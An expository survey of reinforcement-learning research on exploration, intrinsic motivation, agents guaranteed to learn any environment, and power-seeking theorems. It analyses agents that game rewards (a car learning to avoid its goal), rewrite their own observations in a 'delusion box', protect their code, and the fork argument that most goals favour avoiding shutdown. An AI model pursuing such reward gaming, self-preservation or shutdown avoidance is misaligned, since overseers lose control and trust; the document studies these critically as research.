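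Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the return the agent could expect from its current position given only its initial beliefs, and the value of information is how much that expected return changes because of what the agent has since learned. Watching a noisy television gives the agent new observations, but they have no value if they can't raise its return. Searching part of a maze and finding it empty is valuable because it leaves less to search. A position near an icy cliff has a low value of opportunity if walking there often leads to injury. On this account, an agent should approach the cliff only if it could learn something there worth the risk.

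Most learning programs are nothing like this ideal agent. As Lidayan and colleagues note, the usual algorithms don't account for the value of information, which is one reason designers add novelty bonuses. Whether exploration arises from task reward in practice therefore depends on whether training can produce an agent close to this ideal.

### Learning to explore from reward alone

Agents can learn to explore through meta-reinforcement learning, in which they practise on many related tasks and so learn how to learn a new one. Starting in 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. showed that a network with a memory could learn to explore this way without an exploration bonus. In one version, the network played two episodes in the same environment and received reward only for the second, and it learned to use the first to explore.

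Training on reward can also reduce exploration. Lidayan and colleagues reran one of Wang's tasks, in which an agent gets ten pulls on a machine with two levers. One lever pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the first pull pays, the agent can be 90% sure that it has found the better lever, so its best strategy may be never to try the other. The agents tried both levers too often at first, but tried fewer levers on average as training went on.

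Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this kind of exploration requires three conditions. The environment must recur, so that what the agent learns early is still useful later. The agent must be able to remember past episodes. Training must also assign long-horizon credit, so that an action gets credit for rewards it makes possible in later episodes.

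They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a running record of actions, observations and rewards. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate. One task was a bandit, a machine with three levers that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes, where the agent earned 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. The environment stayed the same within each block of episodes. After each episode, a new block began with probability 1/n, so blocks lasted n episodes on average.

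The researchers then weakened one condition at a time. On their scale, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the score of one that knows the environment already:

| Set-up | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
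| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

With the full set-up, the agent did better on the bandit than Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, which scored 0.614. The score fell steadily as blocks got shorter. The effect of memory length was less regular. On the bandit, a memory of 256 tokens did somewhat better than one of 1,024, and the score collapsed only at 32. On Frozen Lake, which has longer episodes, the score had already fallen to 0.120 at 256 tokens.

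These scores measure exploration only indirectly. When every block lasts one episode, a bandit player never gets to use what it has learned, so even a perfect explorer would score about 0. The fall to 0.043 shows that exploration no longer increased reward, but the score would have fallen whether or not the agent had stopped exploring. A low score is equally ambiguous when an agent's memory is too short to hold the results of its tries.

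The record of where the agent went is more direct evidence. In its first three episodes on one Frozen Lake grid, the agent spent 85% of its steps in the start cell and one neighbouring cell, and never reached the goal. Later it spread out and settled on a route. The share of its steps in holes fell from about 9% in those early episodes to 0.2% after the seventh. Falling into a hole in Frozen Lake only ends the episode, so the agent can use what it learns from the fall next time. Rentschler and Roberts also report less useful behaviour. Some agents repeatedly ran into walls, and some found a goal by luck and stopped looking for a nearer one.

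Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they removed credit for later episodes, but on the bandit it didn't. They suggest that the language model was accidentally doing a version of Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each option, draws one at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. In the two-option example, Thompson sampling would draw a payoff of 1 for the unknown option 40% of the time, and so try it 40% of the time, although it compares only immediate rewards. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its record much as random draws would.

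They offer this as a hypothesis, without a theory to back it. Their evidence is that the agent's choices varied a good deal at first across trials with different random histories and became more uniform as it gained experience. In Frozen Lake, where the agent has to estimate rewards many steps ahead, the effect made up for only part of the missing credit.

If they are right, the two mechanisms treat danger very differently. An agent that calculates the value of information avoids the unknown option when the bad outcome is permanent. A Thompson sampler still has a 40% chance of picking it at each step and will almost certainly have tried it within ten steps. This kind of exploration comes from training on task reward alone, but it isn't useful exploration in Good's sense, and it doesn't favour actions the agent can undo.

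Another limit of the experiment is that Rentschler and Roberts trained the network on records of uniformly random actions, so it didn't have to discover anything for itself during training. They tested whether a trained agent explores a new environment of a familiar kind, and both kinds of environment were small.

### How a means becomes an end

Most learning programs can't calculate the value of information, so a designer may get better results by rewarding exploration directly. Natural selection may likewise have made exploration rewarding for animals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) tested this idea by distinguishing fitness, which is what evolution selects for (such as the number of offspring), from reward, which is the signal an individual learns from during its life. They searched for the reward function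 that leads a given learner to the highest average fitness over a range of environments.

Their environment was a grid of 36 cells with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box contained food, but the agent had to open the box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. The agent used Q-learning, and the researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

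Besides rewarding eating, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, and slightly less than zero in every other hungry state. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness in that time, whatever its reward function. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes. Its agents spent the first half of their lives running between the two boxes, so they had already learned the way when the food appeared. Agents with the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box.

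An agent that planned perfectly over its own beliefs would gain nothing from the extra reward, because it would already know what practice with the boxes was worth. The reward makes up for the learner's limits. Unlike the novelty bonuses, it doesn't fade as the boxes become familiar, so it is more like a built-in preference for opening boxes than like curiosity. A stronger preference could do harm. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but spent too little time eating.

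Singh and colleagues think that exploration and play became pleasant to animals in a similar way, because they helped animals to reproduce. There is good evidence that the motive to explore is inborn, rather than learned because exploring leads to food or comfort, as one older theory held. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat. A learned reward also weakens unless it continues to be paired with the original one, while the chance to explore keeps its appeal. It is plausible that natural selection favoured the motive because it was useful, though a simulation with two boxes can only illustrate this, not prove it.

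Singh and colleagues used the same argument to reject a sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. They held that both exist because they served fitness, and that they differ only in how directly they did so.

*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) started from the same hypothesis about evolution and searched for whole programs that compute an intrinsic reward. The search combined up to seven building blocks, such as neural networks and memory buffers, into about 52,000 distinct valid programs, and ran about half of them. Only about 0.5% were clearly better than the rest. The best program, which was new and very simple, trains a network to guess the agent's action from the state that followed and rewards the agent when the guess changes a lot from one state to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of it.

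Alet and colleagues scored the programs by how many different grid cells the agent visited, so it is unsurprising that the winners encourage coverage. Their results on tasks with a score of their own are more informative. In a separate search on a spacecraft-landing task, they looked for the best way to combine intrinsic and task reward. The winning formula starts with intrinsic reward alone and shifts over the agent's lifetime to almost pure task reward.

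With this formula, the best 16 programs did about as well as published curiosity methods on two simulated walking robots, and much better than constant or random bonuses. The formula phases in the task reward slowly even when the bonus is zero, so the comparison doesn't show that curious agents do better than agents that learn from the full task reward throughout.

### When the means replaces the end

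When a designer rewards a means to an end, an agent may pursue the means at the expense of the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a very small reward for the means can cause this. Its example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If an attempt succeeds, the agent moves to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

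With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer wants the agent to pass through the instrumental state and so changes the reward there from −1 to 1. A full round now earns 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, but staying in the instrumental state forever earns 1 per step. The best policy is therefore to stay, which earns −1 per step under the original reward, the lowest average possible.

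Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this example. They mix the true reward r with the long-run value V of each state:

(1 − β)r + βV

For any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the mixture is the worst policy under r if M is large enough and ε small enough. The same problem is expected wherever the agent can't return often to high-reward states but can stay indefinitely in states that only lead to them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. People had judged the ladder a good place to be because it led towards the key, but the learned reward was high there whether or not the agent went on to the key.

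The theorem covers only the three-state example, and real reward functions won't fit the formula exactly. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss exploration bonuses, but the argument also applies to them, because a bonus also rewards something valuable for what it leads to. In the example, a bonus of 2 a step for being in the instrumental state is enough to keep the agent there. A count bonus of 10/√N would fall below that after 25 visits, and the agent would move on. A bonus that never fades, such as empowerment or the prediction error from a noisy television, could keep it there permanently. Fading, which seemed a weakness for open-ended growth, therefore helps keep the agent on its task.

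Lidayan and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to reach a flag. The car loses 1 point of reward for every step until it reaches the flag, which ends the episode. When they added a reward for being far from the bottom of the valley, the car at first got further up the slopes. Later it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the extra reward.

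They also describe a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a number φ, the potential, that measures how good the agent's position and knowledge are, and rewards only the change in it:

bonus = γ · φ(after the step) − φ(before the step)

An agent that stands still keeps the same potential, so with γ close to 1 it earns almost nothing for doing so. For the car, Lidayan and colleagues set the potential φ to a smoothed version of the greatest distance it had reached so far. The car then explored further early on, learned to reach the flag sooner, and did not learn to avoid it. They prove that if φ is bounded and never falls during training, the best policy under the combined reward eventually becomes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

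In another test, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and φ was the number of different levers it had tried. Once it had tried them all, the bonus at γ = 0.9 was 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 whichever lever it pulled, so the bonus no longer affected its choice and the agent settled on the rewarded lever. When the bonus instead encouraged varied behaviour, at ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and others. The combined reward favoured this because one wrong pull in ten reduced the lever reward by an average of 1 per step but added a bonus of about 3.3 per step.

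A designer can therefore encourage exploration without making it a lasting goal. The guarantee applies only to the policy that is best once the potential has nearly stopped rising. Before that, a potential that counts the levers pulled so far rewards the first pull of every lever, including one that breaks the machine.

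## Agents guaranteed to learn any environment, and irreversible harm

An agent designed to eventually do well in any environment may try actions that cause irreversible harm, even if nobody rewards it for exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under one assumption about its environment, an agent with this guarantee will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. This is the strongest formal result supporting the idea that learning agents test every limit they meet.

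### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is called asymptotic optimality, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of it in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The agent acts forever without being reset. The guarantee must hold in every computable environment, meaning any environment where a program could calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. This enormous class includes worlds with traps and worlds whose rules change after a million steps. Cohen and colleagues mention one that gives a reward only when the agent correctly says whether the current step number is prime or composite.

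Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V be the average reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted, and let V* be the highest average that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, with probability 1,

V* − V → 0

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all its steps so far goes to 0. Suppose one lever gives a reward two times in three and another gives the same reward one time in three. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the better one otherwise, meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

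Both standards are more lenient than they sound because of the words "from the same point." Lattimore and Hutter point out that once an agent walks into an inescapable "hell," it counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there.

Even so, they proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard if a program can calculate its discounting. In one environment, pressing "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives none, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another environment, identical in everything the agent has seen, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press, and the deterministic agent never makes a run long enough to discover this.

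This argument need not apply to an agent that acts partly at random. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps and about 14 times in the first million, and it never stops exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used randomness to build Inq, the first agent known to meet the strong standard in all computable environments, provided it doesn't keep planning further and further ahead.

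Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps chosen so that it learns as much as possible. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore. A fixed schedule, such as exploring with probability 1/t at step t, would not be enough. If some feature of the world could be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent on that schedule would, on average, explore at only one of those steps ever.

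### Why such an agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan, carried out for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated.

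A hypothetical factory robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step and passes a red switch every day. Each press of the switch has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, after which its reward is 0 forever, and otherwise does nothing. The robot has pressed the switch nine times and will never press it again.

A second environment could match the real one in everything the robot has experienced, but give the maximum reward forever after the tenth press. If a program can calculate the real environment, a slightly longer program can calculate this one, so the guarantee covers it too. In the second environment, the robot would keep earning 0.5 forever when it could have been earning 1. A robot that stops after nine presses therefore isn't asymptotically optimal.

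The same reasoning applies to a robot that stops after 99 presses, or after any other number. As long as the robot keeps passing the switch, it has to press it infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. It covers plans of any fixed length, as long as a program can compute the plan and recognise the situation in which it starts.

The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses, a 0.7% chance of surviving 500, and no chance of surviving infinitely many. Because the guarantee covers every environment in the class, however improbable, the robot must keep pressing whether or not it thinks the next press is likely to bring paradise.

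The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it covers only opportunities that keep arising in some positive share of all steps. For example, it covers a switch the robot passes every day, but not one it passes only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

### How much the theorem shows

The assumption about the environment, called No Heaven, rules out worlds in which the agent can get close to the maximum reward forever. If the robot already earned nearly 1 at every step, no hidden prize could be much better, so it could ignore the switch. The assumption is mild for anything resembling the real world. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far, including Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

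The size of the class matters more. The proof needs the class to contain all those environments where the next press brings a prize, so it doesn't cover an agent designed only for mazes with known rules. An ordinary deterministic program also can't have the full guarantee, even in its weak form. Lattimore and Hutter showed this with an environment that runs a copy of the program and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the program wouldn't choose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a weakly optimal policy can be "limit computable", meaning that a program can revise its answer until it settles on the right one, but can't determine when it has settled. So the theorem describes an ideal that some researchers aim for, and existing systems may fall well short of it.

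The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the robot would be destroyed. If the robot pressed the switch with probability 1/t on day t, its chance of being destroyed in the first million days, or about 2,700 years, would be only 13%. Its chance of survival would take around 10²⁰⁰ days to fall to 1%. A practical learner would probably explore much faster, but the proof doesn't require it to.

"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for the other outcome. Cohen and colleagues defend it by saying that a person who cannot come to harm has usually lost a great deal of freedom, and that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. But the definition also covers harmless cases. Suppose an engineer improves the guard on the switch after every press, so that the nth press is fatal with probability 1%/n². The robot could then press it forever with a 98% chance of survival, and destruction would count as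 inaccessible because the remaining chance of it shrinks toward zero.

Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction as an accident of exploration. Their argument doesn't require the agent to want danger, or even to represent the outcome as destruction. Because the theorem covers every event, it applies equally to the robot throwing away its tools or standing still for a year. It therefore supports the idea that agents will test boundaries in the broad sense, but not the idea that they will protect themselves or hoard resources. If anything, it counts against self-protection, since an agent that reliably kept away from the switch would lose its guarantee of learning any environment.

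In a forum discussion of the result in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that in real life we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can do well without such exhaustive exploration. One of Hutter's co-authors replied that we can be fairly sure of that, but that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The paper illustrates this choice with an example from one author's childhood. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

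I think the reader's objection and the reply are compatible.

A person who rules out a sudden change in physics is no longer trying to do well in every computable environment, and so does not have to jump.

### AIXI can stop exploring

AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, updates the weight it gives each computable environment as evidence comes in, and explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would nevertheless be weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The same is true of any agent that maximises expected reward under fixed initial beliefs.

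In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. At first, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come and a 25% chance that it has already come, with the rest spread over later dates. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent should explore early.

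If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will ever produce any is then 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action was set to start producing reward at step 5,000, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying.

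How much AIXI explores depends on its prior, the initial weights it gives to possible worlds. For any policy that a program can compute, such as sitting in a corner, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. This prior gives about 99% of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent sits in the corner but gives no reward forever once it leaves. AIXI then expects a reward of at most 0.01 from leaving, so it stays as long as it expects more than that from the corner.

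Experience can't correct the mistake, because while the agent stays put, it observes exactly the same things whether or not the punishment exists. The weights it gives the two possibilities therefore never shift, and it never crosses a limit that exists only in its prior.

Leike and Hutter describe such priors as unlucky or adversarial, and a more natural prior might lead to much more exploration, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural one. This result is awkward for the convergence claim because AIXI is a standard model of ideal intelligence and, with a suitable prior, can imitate almost any behaviour.

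*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the usual remedy of adding an exploration component to AIXI, such as Thompson sampling. Here, the agent samples whole environments instead of payoffs and acts for a while as if each sampled environment were the real one. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem about destruction applies again.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

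In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed replacing AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring the world completely. His agent tries to rule out the candidate environments with the greatest total initial weight. If there are 16 equally likely environments, an observation that eliminates 12 of them is better than one that eliminates 8.

This works when the candidate worlds contain no randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that in worlds with randomness, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise, just as an agent rewarded for surprise kept tossing its coin forever.

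Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore had the agent maximise information gain, which noise does not increase. They showed that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. They also showed that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

A curious agent has a good reason to avoid traps, because getting stuck in one would end its learning. The proof about the red switch doesn't directly apply to such an agent, since the proof relies on a hidden reward that lasts forever, and an agent with a finite amount to learn can't keep making large discoveries forever in any environment. But the agent can avoid only traps it has some reason to expect. If two unmarked doors look equally promising and one leads to a pit, the desire to learn won't help it choose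 the safe one.

On average, the agent's total information gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty. If that uncertainty is 20 bits, then on average at most 200 steps can have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more. Inq uses a prior with finite initial uncertainty, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. It can still keep exploring forever, because infinitely many shrinking gains can have a finite total, as in 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20.

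### The delusion box

An agent could also meet its objective by tampering with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, and asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would set its reward to 1 and leave it there. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a goal would fake the observations that count as reaching that goal, and an agent built to predict its observations correctly would make them all the same.

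The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself, and it can't see real observations while it uses the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box constantly, which doesn't rule out switching the box on briefly to find out how it works. They argue for this conclusion but don't fully prove it, and their argument strictly applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

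All of the four agents except the most curious one rewrite their own senses. If that counts as crossing a limit, then three agents with quite different objectives converge on crossing one.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because once it controls its reward, it only needs to survive. This resembles the self-protection that Omohundro predicted. But an agent that cares only about survival will stop exploring in some environments. If an action once deleted the agent's code for a single step, the agent may never try that action again, even if it has since become harmless.

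### Leaving exploration to someone else

The co-author who answered questions in the forum discussion summed up his attitude to safe exploration as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." In his view, a person or some other trusted party should explore instead. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents arrange things so that a child can break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

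Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does. To explore, it lets a mentor choose the action, and it does so more often the more it expects to learn from watching. They proved that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted.

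Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, two other asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor itself, while handing about 7% of its steps to the mentor. Inq and the other two agents explored until they fell into a trap.

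The comparison gives Mentee an advantage, since only Mentee had access to a mentor that knew where the traps were. It does show that a poor player can be a useful mentor if it plays safely. Mentee's guarantee makes its exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believed the path was safe. And because the guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from the same position, a trapped Mentee would count as doing as well as a mentor in the same trap.

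To guard against such mistakes, a pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible. In the earlier example with a sure 0.5 and an unknown option that might yield nothing, it would value the unknown option at zero and never try it, even if trying it could do no lasting harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies this kind of caution to idealised agents. A thoroughly pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it too needs someone to show it what is safe.

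In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study how much help an agent needs from a mentor. They begin with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes the two, no agent can be sure of doing well. They criticise asymptotic optimality because it would count an agent that chose wrongly as a success. Their own standard compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting point, so an early disaster permanently counts against the agent.

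Their agent asks the mentor what to do whenever its situation is too unlike those it has already asked about, and otherwise relies on what it has learned. This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. For example, if a treatment is right for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it should be about as safe for one with a 3.1 mm spot. Under this and other standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), required the agent only to avoid catastrophe, not to earn any reward.

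The number of questions can be large. If n numbers describe the agent's situation, the upper bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000, more than one every two steps, when n = 10. An agent whose situations fall into a few familiar types might ask far fewer.

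The agent must also be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation. Two positions in a minefield may be a few centimetres apart, with a mine under only one of them. An agent that measured similarity by distance would apply advice about the safe position to the mined one, so its description of the situation would have to include whatever makes the mined position dangerous.

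## Resources and open options under arbitrary goals

An agent that falls into a trap loses nearly all its later options, so it has a reason to avoid traps whatever its task reward, unless the reward lies in the trap. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends this reasoning to anything that helps with many different goals. The usual candidates are staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gathering resources and information, thinking better and keeping options open.

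Whether something helps with many goals also depends on the situation. Alexander Turner, who led the best-known mathematical work on the thesis, gives an example in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. To reach a random point on Earth quickly, most people would start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone whose private jet could fly them directly to that point would not.

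### Three claims in one thesis

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal realization is the claim that certain means help with a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

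Bostrom inferred that agents are likely to pursue resources because resources would help them achieve many different goals. Thorstad objects that agents usually care about several things. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people who pursue money want to rule the world.

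The prediction that learning agents will converge on gathering resources assumes only that they pursue goals, while the warning that they could disempower humanity also assumes that they pursue those goals in catastrophic ways. Much of the philosophical criticism addresses the warning, and some of it doesn't count against the prediction.

### POWER and the fork

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle whether fears of power-seeking machines rest on anything more than imagining machines as people. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a state s, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

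POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted return the agent could get from s under R. It includes the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can choose between two such states, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1).

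Now put the agent at a fork where it can't turn back. The left road leads to a single end state, L. The right road leads to a junction where the agent chooses between two end states, M and N. The agent is patient enough that only the reward in its end state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3:

| L | M | N | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
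| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Four of the six arrangements favour going right, because the best end state is more likely to be one of the two on the right than the only one on the left. If L is shutdown and the right road leads to 999 other end states, going right is better in 999 of every 1,000 arrangements. This is the core of the argument that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

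### What "most reward functions" means

The proof works by swapping rewards. If going left is better, then L has a higher reward than M and N. Swapping the rewards of L and M makes going right better. Each arrangement of rewards that favours left can therefore be paired with its own arrangement that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left.

The same reasoning applies in larger environments if the futures available on one side include a copy of those on the other. In the fork, swapping the labels L and M turns the only long-run future on the left into one of the two on the right. The theorems require this kind of symmetry, which an irregular environment may lack.

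Turner and colleagues also use "most" in a special sense. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count the arrangements that strictly favour each option. For every reward function, at least as many arrangements favour going right as favour any other option. Earlier versions of the result depended on drawing each state's reward independently, but this one does not. The count gives every arrangement equal weight, though, and they acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

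Ties can make the majority much less impressive. If two of the three end states have a reward of 1 and the other has 0, there are three possible arrangements. One strictly favours right, none favours left, and the agent is indifferent in the other two. More arrangements favour right than left, but an agent that is satisfied with most outcomes usually has no reason to prefer the road with more options.

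Patience also matters, because an impatient agent cares about the reward at the junction as well as the rewards at the end states. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and we assign the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 to the three end states and the junction. Going left is better in 14 of the 24 possible arrangements. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, going right is better in 16. When we measure POWER using random rewards between 0 and 1, the junction has 2/3 and L has 1/2 at either discount factor. So an action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner's post describes a similar counterexample, in which a path that leaves the agent no further choices has about a 91% chance of being best.

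For some other environments, Turner and colleagues prove results that hold at every discount factor, but these results require a stricter symmetry. Their more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over the long run, like the patient agent at the fork.

The theorem also compares particular sets of options. Turner's post gives an example that uses the rules of tic-tac-toe, with random rewards for the final boards. At one point, five of the available moves end the game immediately, while a sixth leaves five other final boards within reach. The sixth move is best half the time, and each of the others is best 10% of the time. Continuing the game is therefore the single move most likely to be best, but ending it immediately is still best for half of all goals.

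### Options, control and exploration

POWER and empowerment both increase with the number of futures an agent can choose from, but POWER levels off. A choice among n end states gives log₂ n bits of empowerment. Increasing n from 10 to 1,000 adds 6.6 bits but raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.999, because an agent with ten options can already do nearly as well as possible on an average goal.

POWER also depends on which goals we average over. If the only goal we consider is being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest possible POWER, though its empowerment is zero. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to stay wherever it has the most options, whereas an agent with a task reward keeps its options only until it is time to use one. Turner compares the agent with a task reward to consumers, who earn money to spend it.

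The two measures give similar results for reversible moves. If two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent's POWER therefore changes substantially only when a move is hard to undo.

None of this is about exploration, because V(s) is the return of the best policy in an environment whose rules the agent already knows, which leaves it nothing to discover. An agent that turns right at the fork takes the road it knows leads to more destinations. A learner that had never seen either road would not have this reason to turn right, although the value of information might give it a reason to find out where both roads lead.

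These theorems predict that most agents will avoid dead ends, which are one kind of limit in an environment. Turner and colleagues also expect most optimal agents not to break a vase in a room straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But turning right at the fork can't be undone either, and if a one-way door leads from a small region to a much larger one that resembles it, the theorems predict that most optimal agents will go through. They therefore make no general prediction about whether agents will test limits or avoid them, because the result depends on how much lies on the other side.

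They also describe where agents end up, not the route they take. For most reward functions, a robot shouldn't stay forever at one particular spot by the wall, but it may well pass through that spot on its way somewhere else.

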